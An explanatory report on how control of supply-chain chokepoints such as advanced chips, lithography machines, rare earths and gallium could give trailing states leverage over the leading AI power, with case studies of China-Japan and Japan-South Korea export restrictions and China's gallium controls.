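# Chip and critical-mineral chokepoints as leverage against an AI leader

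## How control of a supply-chain step could deter a stronger state

A chokepoint is a step in a supply chain that one firm or state controls and that has no good short-term substitute. Advanced AI depends on several. Taiwan makes the most advanced chips, the Netherlands makes the machines that print them, and China refines most of the world's rare earths and produces almost all of its gallium. All three trail the United States, the AI leader, whose developers have the most capable AI systems and the most computing power.

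Control of such a step may give a trailing state leverage, meaning the ability to change another state's decision by threatening to withhold something it needs. In *Challenges to Chokepoints*, the Harvard researcher Dylan contrasts two routes open to a middle power, a state with real economic or technical weight that is neither the United States nor China. It can try to build chips, data centres and models at home, at great expense and probably some way behind the leaders. Or it can hold one piece the leaders cannot do without. Rishi Sunak, the former British prime minister, has suggested this second route as an "ASML strategy", after the Dutch firm that makes the chip-printing machines. It is much less clear whether holding such a piece would deter the United States from anything. That depends on how badly the United States would suffer without the piece, for how long, and what it could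 do in return.

### From minerals to data centres

The rare earths are 17 metals. A few of them, chiefly neodymium and scarcer "heavy" ones such as dysprosium and terbium, go into the strongest permanent magnets. Manufacturers use these magnets in motors, disk drives, cooling fans and the stages that move silicon wafers inside chipmaking machines. Deposits are fairly common, but chemically separating a mixed concentrate into individual oxides is hard. China mined 60% and refined 91% of magnet rare earths in 2024, according to *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront*, from the International Energy Agency (IEA). Its share of finished magnets is higher still, up from about half in 2005. New projects in the United States and higher output in Malaysia reduced China's refining share to 85% in 2025, according to the IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining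 investment* (2026).

Gallium is a by-product of processing bauxite, the ore of aluminium. Its compounds are used in fast, power-tolerant chips for radar, telecommunications and high-performance computers. China accounts for 99% of the world's primary gallium production, according to the US Geological Survey's *Gallium* (Schnebele, 2026). It also accounts for about 60% of the production of germanium, which goes into optical fibre and infrared lenses. These minerals affect AI less directly than later steps in the supply chain do, so a state that withholds them puts pressure on the leader's whole economy, including car and missile production, more than on its data centres.

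Chipmakers print circuits with a lithography machine, which projects a pattern of light onto a wafer coated with a light-sensitive chemical. The plant then etches the pattern into the surface and repeats the process for each layer. Finer patterns need shorter wavelengths. Deep-ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines use 193-nanometre light and serve chip generations from 40 nanometres down to 7. ASML dominates that market, and its only competitor is Nikon of Japan. For generations of 5 nanometres and below, chipmakers use extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which use 13.5-nanometre light. ASML makes all of them, currently about 70 a year. To produce the light, a laser strikes droplets of tin, twice each, 50,000 times a second, and heats them to 220,000 degrees Celsius. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine directs it through a vacuum with mirrors that only the German firm Zeiss can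 make.

The machines go to fabrication plants, or fabs. Market analysts at TrendForce estimate that Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) had 72.5% of contract chipmaking sales in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 5.9% for Samsung of South Korea and 5.4% for China's SMIC (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026). Those figures cover all types of chips. TSMC's share is higher for leading AI chips, almost all of which it makes, according to Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026*.

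American companies design most of those chips. Nvidia, in California, has more than 85% of the market for AI chips by one count, while Stanford HAI puts its share of the world's total AI computing power at a little over 60%. Most of the rest comes from chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. The two figures probably differ because they count different things, since Google keeps many of its chips for its own use. China's main designer, Huawei, will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, according to an estimate in *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of data from the American research group Epoch AI. A finished AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, a strength of the South Korean firms SK Hynix and Samsung, and advanced packaging, which joins memory and logic into one unit. Demand for these parts is putting increasing strain on the supply chain, according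 to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026).

The United States dominates the end of the chain. Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72% of AI computing power has ended up there since 2022, and about 10% in China. In a separate count of chip ownership, Epoch AI found that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world total at the end of 2025.

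A cutoff of chips would leave these data centres running, because it stops only new supply. It would still set the leader back, because the stock of computing power grows quickly. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. At that steady pace, and ignoring chips that wear out, a leader that received no new chips for a year would end the year with about 40% of the computing power it would otherwise have had.

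### What counts as a chokepoint

*How to Fight an Economic War* (Fishman, 2026) sets three tests for a true chokepoint, and a large market share alone does not meet them. One country, or a group of close allies, must have a near monopoly. Buyers must have no substitute in the short term. The holder must be able to do a great deal of harm while suffering little itself.

American tariffs are not a true chokepoint because the United States lacks a monopoly. It is the world's largest importer but takes only about 13% of global imports, so a country shut out of its market can still sell to nearly nine-tenths of the world market. In a true chokepoint, one state controls most of the market. A chokepoint also requires a lack of substitutes, and China's medical masks did not meet this condition. In January 2020 the United States bought roughly three-quarters of its masks from China, and it ran short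 when Beijing curbed exports. Within a year, American factories had quadrupled their output of N95 masks and ended the dependence. A rare-earth mine, by contrast, typically takes nine years to reach production.

Rare earths are again Fishman's clearest case of a cutoff that would hurt the target more than the seller. China earned about $3.4 billion from exporting rare earths and magnets in 2024. He cites an estimate by US Geological Survey researchers that losing 30% of its neodymium would cost the United States 2.2% of its GDP, or more than $600 billion. China would lose even less revenue by withholding gallium from the United States, since American imports of the metal totaled about $15 million in 2025, by Schnebele's figures. Chips and lithography machines meet the tests of monopoly and substitution at least as well as any mineral does, but the firms that sell them depend on those sales.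 Nvidia and Apple are two of TSMC's largest customers, so a Taiwanese government that cut them off would hurt Taiwan's most important company.

### Deterrence and compellence

Deterrence by punishment means preventing a state from doing something by threatening to impose costs if it does. Compellence, a term the economist Thomas Schelling coined in *Arms and Influence* (1966), means using threats or harm to make a state stop something it is doing or undo something it has done. Suppose the AI leader is considering denying its allies access to its best models. A chip-producing ally that warns it would halt shipments in response is trying to deter the leader. If the leader has already cut off access and the ally halts shipments until it is restored, the ally is using compellence.

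Schelling thought compellence was usually harder than deterrence. A deterred state carries on as before and can say it never meant to act, while a compelled state has to change course publicly, by a deadline and under visible pressure. Both kinds of threat need a promise to withhold or lift the cutoff if the leader complies, because a leader that expects the cutoff whatever it does has no reason to give way.

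The two aims also call for different handling of the chokepoint. On American export controls, Fishman argues that Washington should let China grow more dependent on American technology and keep the cutoff in reserve if it wants to deter an invasion of Taiwan, but cut off the technology now if it wants to weaken China's forces beforehand. By the same reasoning, a state that wants to deter the United States has to keep selling to it reliably and at a reasonable price, so that the United States is still dependent when a crisis comes.

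### Where the power comes from

The economist Albert Hirschman's *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) argues that trade gives a state power over its partner because the state can stop the trade. How much power depends on what the partner would lose and how hard it would be to find another supplier or customer. The economic historian Barry Eichengreen describes this "influence effect" as the start of what scholars now call geoeconomics. Hirschman had in mind Nazi Germany's trade with south-eastern Europe, where a big economy made small ones dependent on it. But a small supplier of something irreplaceable can also have influence over a much larger state, provided that the larger state would lose more if the trade stopped.

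Hirschman dealt mainly with pairs of countries. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, extend the argument to networks. Large networks tend to grow unevenly, so a few hubs end up with far more connections than the rest. Money, data or goods then pass through those hubs, and a state with legal authority over one of them can exploit it in two ways, which Farrell and Newman together call weaponized interdependence. It can watch what passes through (the panopticon effect) or shut an adversary out (the chokepoint effect).

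A state that hosts a hub can use it as leverage only if it also has domestic institutions able to give the hub orders. Farrell and Newman compare two networks. In financial messaging, the system through which banks arrange transfers, the United States and its allies together had the laws and agencies both to collect information and to cut countries off. The United States could also make internet companies hand over information, but it had no domestic institutions that could order them to exclude whole countries. In the AI supply chain, the key institution is export licensing, which requires government approval for each shipment. A licensing office can slow or target supply without announcing a ban, and because applicants must name their customers, it also learns which customers depend on which supplies.

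The United States was at the centre of both of those networks. But Farrell and Newman stress that control of a hub does not simply follow from market size or military strength, which leaves room for weaker states to control one. By 2025 this was happening in practice. Farrell writes in *The Weaponized World Economy* that the United States now faces methods it had used on others for two decades.

The main objection comes from the liberal school of international relations. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye accept that some states are more central to networks than others, but they expect networks to have several hubs and lopsided dependence to shrink as others fill the gaps. How far this weakens a chokepoint depends partly on speed, because a chokepoint gives little leverage if the gaps fill within months, but a government may face the threat for several terms of office if they take ten years to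 fill.

### Why substitution decides the damage

Most critical minerals make up a tiny part of what a finished product costs. Tripling rare-earth prices would add just 0.1% to the cost of a car, according to the IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026*, which implies that rare earths account for about 0.05% of that cost. A carmaker could absorb the higher price without much trouble, but losing the supply would stop it from selling cars whose motors need rare-earth magnets.

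Economists put this into numbers with the elasticity of substitution, written here as *s*, which measures how easily a producer can replace one input with others. In early 2022 a group of economists used it to estimate what Germany would lose if Russian energy stopped. The *Appendix to “What if?”* (2022) sets out the production function behind their work. Measured against the situation before a cutoff, it becomes

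$$\frac{Y}{Y_0}=\left[a\left(\frac{E}{E_0}\right)^{r}+(1-a)\right]^{1/r},\qquad r=\frac{s-1}{s}$$

Here *E* is the supply of the input, *Y* is output, and *E*₀ and *Y*₀ are their levels before the cutoff. The input's initial share of costs is *a*, and all other inputs stay fixed. At *s* = 1 the expression reduces to (*E*/*E*₀) raised to the power *a*, so a shortage of an input with a small cost share has little effect on output. At *s* = 0 no substitution is possible, and output falls in proportion to the input's supply, however small its cost share.

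An input with a cost share of 0.1% has *a* = 0.001. If its supply is halved at *s* = 1, output falls to 0.5 to the power 0.001, or 0.9993 of its previous level, a loss of about 0.07%. At *s* = 0.1, *r* is −9, and 0.5 to the power −9 is 512. The bracket is then 0.001 × 512 + 0.999 = 1.511. Raising this to the power −1/9 gives 0.955, a loss of 4.5%. At *s* = 0.05, *r* is −19, 0.5 to the power −19 is 524,288, and the loss is 28%. The same cut to the same input, at the same price, does about 400 times as much damage at *s* = 0.05 as at *s* = 1.

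The depth of the cut matters nearly as much. For the same input, the formula gives these losses of output:

| Elasticity *s* | Supply cut by 10% | Supply cut by 30% | Supply cut by 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.04% | 0.07% |
| 0.2 | 0.01% | 0.08% | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 0.02% | 0.3% | 4.5% |
| 0.05 | 0.03% | 3.3% | 28% |
| 0 | 10% | 30% | 50% |

A small cut in supply does almost nothing unless substitution is completely impossible. Whoever controls the supply-chain step therefore needs to make a large cut, and anything that reduces it, such as stockpiles, smuggling or resale through third countries, helps the target far out of proportion to the tonnage involved.

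Estimates of *s* are uncertain, especially for a cut larger than any the industry has experienced. The *Appendix to "What if?"* cites a survey of earlier studies that estimates short-run *s* at about 0.22 for energy in general, 0.18 for natural gas and only 0.02 for heating oil. *What if?* (Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues, 2024), the journal version, concluded that Germany's losses would be substantial but manageable because firms would substitute. The original headline range was 0.5% to 3% of GDP. *The "Baqaee-Farhi Approach" and a Russian Gas Embargo* (Geerolf, 2023) replied that such estimates are strongly biased towards small effects. Estimates of mineral losses may instead be biased towards large effects. China's entire rare-earth exports equal about 0.012% of American GDP. In the formula, a 30% cut to an input that small reduces output by 2.2%, the neodymium figure above, only if *s*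 is below about 0.04, which means almost no substitution. That is believable for the first months of a shortage, but much less so for a whole year.

Substitution is also much easier in some uses than in others, which a single number for the economy doesn't show. Schnebele notes that silicon competes with gallium arsenide in solar cells and some mobile phones, but that many defence applications have no effective substitute for gallium-based chips. A low *s* in one industry does less harm if workers and capital can move to where the shortage is worst, but they seldom can in the short run.

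The value of *s* rises with time. In the first weeks a factory is limited to its existing machines and designs. Later its engineers redesign the part, its buyers find another seller, and somebody builds a new plant. This quickly weakens the threat. In the table, when *s* rises from 0.05 to 0.2, still a low figure, the damage from losing half the input drops from 28% to 0.4%. The speed of substitution varies greatly. Refining projects outside the leading producer countries cost from 20% to more than 150% more to build, according to the IEA, and one important step in making rare-earth magnets has only one equipment supplier outside China. The IEA projects that the top refiner's share of rare earths will fall from 85% to 70% by 2035 if planned projects stay on schedule. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that the United States can break China's hold in two years.

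Using a chokepoint weakens it, and even threatening to use it may begin to weaken it. Fishman observes that targets start adapting as soon as a new restriction takes effect, so he advises against tightening pressure step by step.

### Three conditions for leverage

From interviews with former American and Dutch officials, Dylan draws three conditions that a middle power must meet before a chokepoint gives it real leverage:

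1. The target cannot easily substitute for what the holder controls.
2. The cutoff costs the target more than it costs the holder.
3. The holder can withstand the target's retaliation, at least for as long as the dispute lasts.

The cost condition makes more sense if each side's loss is measured against the size of its economy rather than in dollars, because a loss that the United States would barely notice could put the Netherlands into recession. The outcome also depends on how much loss each side will tolerate politically. Fishman regards a low tolerance for economic pain as the chief American weakness in such conflicts, since the White House has tended to retreat when markets fall. If he is right, a holder might succeed with less damage than the cost condition implies. A holder also cannot always choose who gets hurt. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor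 supply shocks as the United States, so a general halt in Taiwanese chip production would hit the leader's main rival harder than the leader.

Fishman wrote his tests with American power in mind, and they do not cover retaliation, which matters most when the target is the stronger state. The leader can retaliate by withholding a part or software that the chokepoint holder's industry needs. It can also use finance or military protection to retaliate. The Netherlands and Taiwan both rely on the United States for their security, while China does not and has a far larger economy to absorb the damage.

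## Earlier cutoffs: rare earths to Japan and chip chemicals to South Korea

The standard example of a mineral cutoff is China's reported halt of rare-earth shipments to Japan in September 2010. In 2019, Japan restricted exports of three chemicals that South Korean factories needed to make chips and screens. Both disputes are over, and researchers have had time to study how the targets adapted. China has been restricting mineral exports to Japan again since January 2026, which tests how well Japan's earlier adaptations work.

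### The 2010 halt

On 7 September 2010 a Chinese trawler collided with two Japanese coastguard ships near the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims. The coastguard arrested the captain, and China demanded his release. On 22 and 23 September newspapers in New York and Tokyo reported that China had stopped shipping rare earths to Japan, which bought about 90% of its supply from China. Japanese prosecutors released the captain on 24 September.

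Both governments denied that there was an embargo, and China's export quotas could also explain the missing shipments. China had been tightening its limits on rare-earth exports since 2005, according to China Brief's *An Economic Assessment of China's Rare Earth Policy*. In July 2010, two months before the collision, China cut the year's export quota by about 40%. Exporters with little quota left might have slowed deliveries in September without being ordered to. An embargo should have reduced arrivals of every kind of rare earth at every port, but the political scientist Iain Johnston saw no obvious pattern in Japanese customs data.

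Many scholars nevertheless treat the halt as deliberate, among them Vekasi (2018), in *Politics, Markets, and Rare Commodities*. *Market structure and economic sanctions*, by Gholz and Hughes (2021), is the fullest reply to Johnston. They point out that the trade is tiny by volume, so one small ship carrying some smuggled rare earths could have met much of Japan's normal demand and hidden the drop. A reporter who covered the industry for Japan's main business newspaper told them that Beijing had clearly given an order, and that Chinese customs houses often carry out central orders unevenly. They admit they have no evidence of what Chinese leaders decided among themselves. But Japanese officials and buyers believed they faced an embargo, so their reactions still show how a target behaves.

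Japan gave way on the immediate issue by releasing the captain. According to Gholz and Hughes, China ended the embargo when he came home, but the embargo did not change who controlled the islands. An actual shortage cannot explain the release, which came only two days after the first reports of a halt in exports. Fear of a shortage might explain it, but China was also putting pressure on Japan in other ways, having broken off high-level contacts and detained four employees of a Japanese construction company.

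Prices rose most after the crisis had passed. *China and Rare Earth Supply Chains* (Sanderson, 2026) puts the price of dysprosium oxide at $91 a kilogram in January 2009 and $2,377 in August 2011. The peak came eleven months after the captain's release, so tight quotas and panic buying explain it better than the halt does. The quotas and panic buying also hurt buyers who had no part in the dispute. The United States, the European Union and Japan complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2012 and won their case in 2014, and China relaxed its restrictions in 2015.

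### How Japanese buyers adapted

Gholz and Hughes chose this episode because it should have favoured China, which had a near monopoly on rare earths, while Japan's manufacturers were among the world's largest users. In their theory, the damage from a sanction depends on how far the sanctioning country dominates supply, how far the target country dominates demand, and how easily the target's buyers can adjust. They interviewed officials, traders and manufacturers in Japan in 2014 to find out what buyers had done, and concluded that Japan had largely escaped the harm.

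Stockpiles gave companies time. One Japanese rare-earth firm, Santoku, held a year's supply of grinding waste from magnet factories. It could have recycled this into new magnets immediately, although this had been unprofitable at pre-crisis prices. Its customers asked it to increase the stockpile to two years' supply instead of using it. This suggests they were more worried about the future than short of material, and such hoarding would have pushed prices up.

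Manufacturers also learned to use less of the rare earths. Hitachi Metals cut the amount of dysprosium in its motor magnets, and Toyota later developed a magnet that needs less of certain rare earths. Demand for yttrium fell partly because LEDs were replacing fluorescent lamps, a change unrelated to the cutoff. In 2014 an association of Japanese metal producers told the trade ministry that demand for some rare earths had not recovered even after supplies returned to normal.

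New supply took longer and needed public money. In 2011 the state-owned Japan Organisation for Metals and Energy Security (JOGMEC) and the trading house Sojitz put $250 million into Lynas, which mines rare earths in Australia and refines them in Malaysia. Prices then collapsed, and the American producer Molycorp went bankrupt in 2015. Lynas survived because its Japanese backers supported it. China's share of Japan's rare-earth imports fell from about 90% before the crisis to around 60% a decade later.

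The chief economist of Mizuho's research institute estimates that the 2010 restrictions cost Japan about 0.9% of its GDP, according to CFi.CN's *Japanese companies issue frequent rare-earth shortage warnings* (2026). That would be about $50 billion, which is hard to reconcile with the mild effects that companies described to Gholz and Hughes, though the estimate may include the price spike that followed. The embargo was short, and Gholz and Hughes accept that China may never have been fully committed to it, so their evidence cannot show how Japan would have coped with a complete, year-long cutoff.

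### Innovation outside China

High prices also changed what companies invented. *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* (Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues, 2025) argues that this effect was strong enough to help the foreign industries that the restrictions should have harmed. The argument depends on the elasticity of substitution, *s*. When *s* is below 1, a producer cannot cut its use of an input as fast as the price rises, so the input takes up a growing share of its costs. The paper reports that rare-earth prices rose by factors of 10 to 45. In the production function set out earlier, an input that starts at 0.1% of costs, with *s* at 0.2, would reach about 0.6% after a tenfold rise and 2% after a 45-fold one. Inventions that reduce use of the input become far more valuable, and companies shift their research towards them.

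To test this, they estimated how much of each rare earth every manufacturing industry needs, directly and through its suppliers, and how hard each element is to replace. They then compared more exposed industries with less exposed ones before and after 2010. They used a language model to identify patents in a worldwide database that describe better ways of using rare earths, and to match each patent to an industry.

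Outside China, patents for using rare earths more efficiently or doing without them surged. The 2025 version of the study drew on nearly 30,000 patents and found that the most exposed industries built up a 7.4% larger stock of such patents, according to NDTV's *Harvard Study Says China's Rare Earth Restrictions Drive Innovation Abroad*. Export growth also rose in more exposed industries relative to less exposed ones in the same country. For an industry one standard deviation more exposed than average, the relative increase between 2002–2009 and 2010–2018 was 0.35 percentage points a year, which adds up to about 3% over eight years. The effect was especially large in Europe and Japan.

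Demand for electronics and electric motors, which use a lot of rare earths, was growing anyway, so some of the gain might have come without the restrictions. But China's own rare-earth-using industries had plentiful supplies and saw no similar growth in exports, which suggests that demand doesn't explain all of the gain.

Comparing industries also cannot show whether a country gained or lost overall, so Alfaro and colleagues built a model of world trade in which China is the only supplier and taxes its exports. When technology is fixed in the model, China gains a great deal and other countries lose considerably. Once companies can redirect their research, the foreign losses almost disappear and China keeps only a modest gain. A target that can hold out for several years therefore has much less to fear than one that must settle within months.

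### The part that stayed Chinese

Japan's new supply was mostly light rare earths, such as neodymium. Sanderson, writing for the British defence institute RUSI, notes that very little dysprosium was produced commercially outside China before 2025. Part of the reason is geological. Dysprosium makes up about 0.6% of the rare earths in a typical sample of monazite and only 0.03% in bastnaesite, the main ore at the largest American mine. The richest sources of heavy rare earths are clays in southern China and Myanmar, and Chinese companies process the output of both.

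Investment followed the same pattern. JOGMEC first invested in Lynas in 2011 but did not make its first equity deal for producing heavy rare earths there until 2023, when it contributed A$200 million. Lynas began processing heavy rare earths in Malaysia in 2025, and that year JOGMEC and a partner agreed to put up to €110 million into a French refinery. In March 2026 Lynas agreed to sell Japan up to 75% of its heavy rare-earth oxides. The agreement also covers 5,000 tonnes a year of neodymium and praseodymium, for which Japanese buyers will pay at least $110 a kilogram. This price floor protects Lynas from the kind of price collapse that ruined Molycorp, but Japanese buyers must keep paying it even when Chinese supplies are cheaper.

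Inventions that save dysprosium reduce Japan's need for it but do not provide another seller. Low prices after 2015 gave private companies little reason to look for one. In January 2026 China supplied about 76% of Japan's rare-earth imports, according to a Bloomberg count that Sanderson cites. One month is a poor guide to the trend, especially when total imports are falling, but the figure is well above the 60% Japan had once reached.

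### Japan's controls on South Korea, 2019 to 2023

In 2019 it was Japan that controlled the chokepoint. The previous October, South Korea's Supreme Court had ordered Nippon Steel to compensate four Koreans for forced labour during the Second World War. Japan's position is that a treaty of 1965 settled all such claims. On 1 July 2019 its trade ministry announced that exporters would soon need a separate licence for each shipment of three materials to South Korea:

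- Hydrogen fluoride, which chip plants use to etch and clean wafers.
- Photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used in lithography.
- Fluorinated polyimide, a tough transparent film for folding screens.

In August Japan also removed South Korea from its list of trusted destinations, which qualify for simpler licensing. Japanese officials cited lapses in South Korea's export controls and said the measures were not retaliation. The South Korean government called them retaliation for the court rulings and complained to the WTO.

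Japanese firms made roughly 90% of the world's photoresist and fluorinated polyimide and 70% of its high-purity hydrogen fluoride. In the first five months of 2019, Japan supplied 92% of South Korea's imports of photoresist, 94% of its fluorinated polyimide and 44% of its hydrogen fluoride, according to the Korea International Trade Association. As with rare earths, the seller had far less revenue at stake than the buyer. South Korea paid $144 million for the three chemicals in those months, and it had exported chips worth about $127 billion in 2018.

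Japanese exports of hydrogen fluoride to South Korea fell to zero in August 2019. Japan approved the first licences for photoresist in early August, for hydrogen fluoride gas at the end of the month, and for the liquid form in November. In the meantime, Samsung and SK Hynix relied on their stocks and tested other suppliers, and neither reported stopping a plant for lack of materials. The value of South Korea's chip exports fell by about a quarter in 2019, but memory prices had started to fall the year before, and exports grew again in 2020.

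Hydrogen fluoride was the easiest of the chip chemicals to replace. Japan's share of South Korea's hydrogen fluoride imports fell from 42% in 2018 to 13% in 2020 and about 8% in 2022. The value of those imports from Japan fell from $67 million in 2018 to $9 million in 2020. The Korean firm Soulbrain expanded its production of the high-purity liquid, and SK Materials began to make the gas. Both built on South Korea's existing chemical industry. The government also promised 7.8 trillion won (over $6 billion) over seven years for research on materials, parts and equipment. But Korean purifiers bought much of their raw acid from China, so part of the dependence shifted there.

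Photoresist was much harder to replace. Japan's share of imports fell only from 93% in 2018 to 77% in 2022, and the real drop was smaller because Samsung bought some of its resist for EUV lithography from a Belgian joint venture of the Japanese firm JSR, which customs statistics record as a Belgian import. Switching is slow because a chipmaker has to adjust a resist to its own process and test it at length before using it on expensive wafers. Still, a Korean company, Dongjin Semichem, got an EUV resist into Samsung's production by the end of 2022. For folding screens, Samsung largely avoided the problem by using very thin glass instead of the polyimide film.

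The restrictions also hurt Japan. Its hydrogen fluoride makers lost much of their South Korean business and did not regain most of it. South Koreans boycotted Japanese goods and trips to Japan, and Japan's beer exports to South Korea fell to zero in October 2019. South Korea's government announced that it would end an agreement to share military intelligence with Japan, then suspended that decision in November under American pressure.

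The quarrel ended in March 2023, when South Korea's new president, Yoon Suk Yeol, announced that a Korean foundation would compensate the victims instead of Japanese companies. Japan lifted the controls on the three materials later that month, and South Korea withdrew its WTO complaint. Japan got much of what it wanted in the forced-labour dispute, but the controls probably had little to do with it. The previous South Korean government had refused to yield when the supply risk was at its worst. Yoon yielded after his country had replaced most of its Japanese hydrogen fluoride, and he wanted closer ties with Japan and the United States because of the threat from North Korea.

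### China's controls on Japan since January 2026

In November 2025 Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said that an attack on Taiwan could prompt a Japanese military response if it threatened Japan's survival. China demanded that she retract the remark, and she refused. On 6 January 2026 China's commerce ministry banned exports of "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to the Japanese armed forces and to anyone else who might strengthen them. The ministry did not list the goods (Chavez, 2026, *Japan decries Chinese export restrictions that could cripple defenses*), so Japanese buyers could not tell which orders the ban covered.

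In February the ministry banned dual-use exports to 20 entities, including aerospace and shipbuilding subsidiaries of Mitsubishi Heavy Industries. It put 20 others on a watch list, including Subaru and the magnet maker TDK. In June it announced another 20 names for each list (Yan, 2026, *China tightens dual-use export controls on Japanese entities*). A foreign ministry spokesperson repeated that China's aim is to prevent Japan's "remilitarization" and stop it from acquiring nuclear weapons (Global Times, 2026, *Export controls on Japan aim to prevent 'remilitarization,' nuclear ambitions*).

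China's restrictions on rare earths are now undoubtedly official policy. *China's Strategic Design and Cautious Calibration of Rare Earth Leverage* (2026), from RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, contrasts the brief, informal halt of 2010 with the licensing system that China has since written into law. In April 2025, during its trade dispute with the United States, China began requiring export licences for seven medium and heavy rare earths.

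Chinese trade data show that the pressure has been selective. By June 2026 China had exported no dysprosium or terbium to Japan all year, according to The Straits Times' *Xi pressures Takaichi by throttling key China mineral exports to Japan* (2026). Its exports of yttrium, which is used in jet-engine coatings and chipmaking equipment, were running at about 1% of their 2025 volume. Shipments of some forms of tungsten, a metal used in cutting tools, had been zero since January. Exports of light rare earths continued without major disruption.

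China did not need to restrict light rare earths, and it might have gained little by doing so. Japan can buy neodymium from Lynas, so if China withheld it, Chinese sellers would lose a market and Japan would suffer limited damage. Japan's spending after 2010 seems to have secured its supply of light rare earths, which was the easier part of the problem, and China is now applying pressure through heavy rare earths. Buyers can also prepare by recycling. Mitsubishi Materials already gets about 70% of its tungsten from recycled scrap, a strategy that Japanese metal companies adopted after 2010.

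The damage has built up slowly. According to CFi.CN, nearly 200 Japanese company filings in May and June mentioned rare earths, and in more than two-thirds of them the company said export controls had hurt or might hurt its business. Many of these were warnings about the future. The watchmaker Citizen, for example, said production had not yet suffered. By July the shortage was starting to affect the wider economy, according to *Corporate Japan's rare-earth warnings get louder as China keeps the spigot closed* (Sugiyama and Suzuki, 2026).

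Yttrium is the most urgent case. China has effectively blocked sales to Japan since November 2025, and in October 2026 Japan had only a few months of stocks left, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised by Naumova (2026) in *Kommersant*. The shortage could become acute before the end of the year, according to Stenlund (2026), in *Japan är nära att få slut på viktig metall*. A kilogram sold for $9 inside China and for $1,150 to $1,175 outside it, about 130 times as much. This gap gives smugglers and new producers a strong incentive, but smuggling carries legal risks and a new separation plant takes years to build. Japan's stocks have lasted through almost a year of cutoff, far longer than the 2010 dispute, but it still needs a supplier.

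Japan has made no public concession. The head of Sumitomo Electric, a large tungsten buyer, said in June that talks with the Chinese government would be needed if the situation continued. Japan has joined a pledge by the Group of Seven industrial democracies to rely on no single country for more than 60% of rare earths by 2030. Total rare-earth supply could easily meet that target even if almost all dysprosium, terbium and yttrium still came from China.

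The Japanese government also asked the United States to press China to ease the controls. It hoped American companies would lobby for this too, since a lack of Japanese parts could disrupt their own production. The Straits Times judges that China set the restrictions at a level meant to hurt Japan without provoking the United States. If so, China is more cautious with the United States, the AI leader, than with its ally, and Japan's best hope of relief may be to get the United States to treat the shortage as its own problem.

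Takaichi travelled to Shenzhen in November 2026 for the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. She and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, shook hands twice but held no bilateral talks, according to The Korea Times' *From tarmac to APEC summit table, Japan's PM cuts a lonely figure* (2026). When a reporter asked whether Japan would intervene in a war over Taiwan, she declined to answer a hypothetical question. She said Japan's position had not changed since 1972, when it declared that it "fully understands and respects" China's claim to the island. She neither repeated nor withdrew the remark that had angered Beijing.

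## China's gallium and germanium controls, 2023 to 2026

In 2023 China began restricting exports of two minor metals, gallium and germanium, in response to American chip controls. Unlike the earlier disputes, which targeted American allies, this one was aimed at the United States, the AI leader. The restrictions multiplied the price of both metals outside China, but there is no sign that the United States dropped a chip control because of them.

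### What the metals do and where they come from

Most chips, including AI processors, are made of silicon, but gallium compounds do some jobs better. Electrons move faster through gallium arsenide than through silicon, which suits it to the amplifiers that mobile phones use to transmit radio signals. Gallium nitride tolerates higher voltages and temperatures and wastes less power, so engineers use it in power converters for data centres and electric cars. In radar, it lets smaller modules track targets in finer detail from farther away. In May 2025 the American contractor Raytheon delivered its first AN/TPY-2 missile-defence radar with an array built entirely from gallium nitride chips, according to Argus' *European Ga, Ge prices surge on supply squeeze* (2025).

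Germanium is mainly an optical material. A little of it in the glass core of an optical fibre raises the core's refractive index, which keeps the light inside. Germanium also lets infrared light through, so manufacturers make it into lenses for heat-seeking missiles such as the Javelin. *Germanium* (Tolcin, 2026) lists fibre as the largest American use, followed by infrared optics. Satellites also carry solar cells built on germanium wafers.

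Gallium and germanium are both produced as by-products. A tonne of bauxite contains about 50 grams of gallium. When a refinery dissolves bauxite to extract alumina, the raw material of aluminium, some gallium dissolves too, and a plant with the right equipment can capture it on a special resin. Germanium comes from the residues of zinc smelting and from coal ash. World output is therefore small, at about 900 tonnes of primary gallium in 2025 and 210 tonnes of germanium in 2022. Supply also responds weakly to price, because no company will refine more bauxite just to get the gallium. The US Geological Survey (USGS) estimates that a 10% price rise increases supply in the short run by only about 4% for gallium and 7% for germanium.

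China produces nearly all the world's gallium. *Beyond Rare Earths*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, credits the country's huge aluminium industry and state encouragement to install recovery equipment. Geology doesn't explain China's share, since the world's bauxite contains more than a million tonnes of gallium. Chinese gallium flooded the market from about 2010, and producers in Kazakhstan, Hungary and Germany closed between 2013 and 2016. One Chinese company, Sunresin, also makes as much as 90% of the best recovery resin, and China put the extraction technology on its export-control list in January 2025. A new producer would also risk Chinese plants, which can make 1,600 tonnes a year, using their spare capacity to push the price back down.

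### From licences to a ban and back

China's early measures each followed an American one. Wachtmeister (2025), in *China's mineral export restrictions*, sets out the sequence:

| American chip control | Chinese mineral control |
|---|---|
| October 2022: limits on selling China advanced chips and chipmaking machines. The Netherlands and Japan join in March 2023. | July 2023: exporters will need a licence for gallium and germanium from 1 August. |
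| 17 October 2023: tighter limits on the same goods. | 20 October 2023: exporters will need a licence for graphite, used in batteries. |
| 2 December 2024: a further package, which also blacklists 140 Chinese chip firms. | 3 December 2024: a ban on selling gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States. |

The time China took to respond to new American technology controls shrank from nine months to three days and then to one. Wachtmeister takes this as evidence that China mainly aimed to deter further controls.

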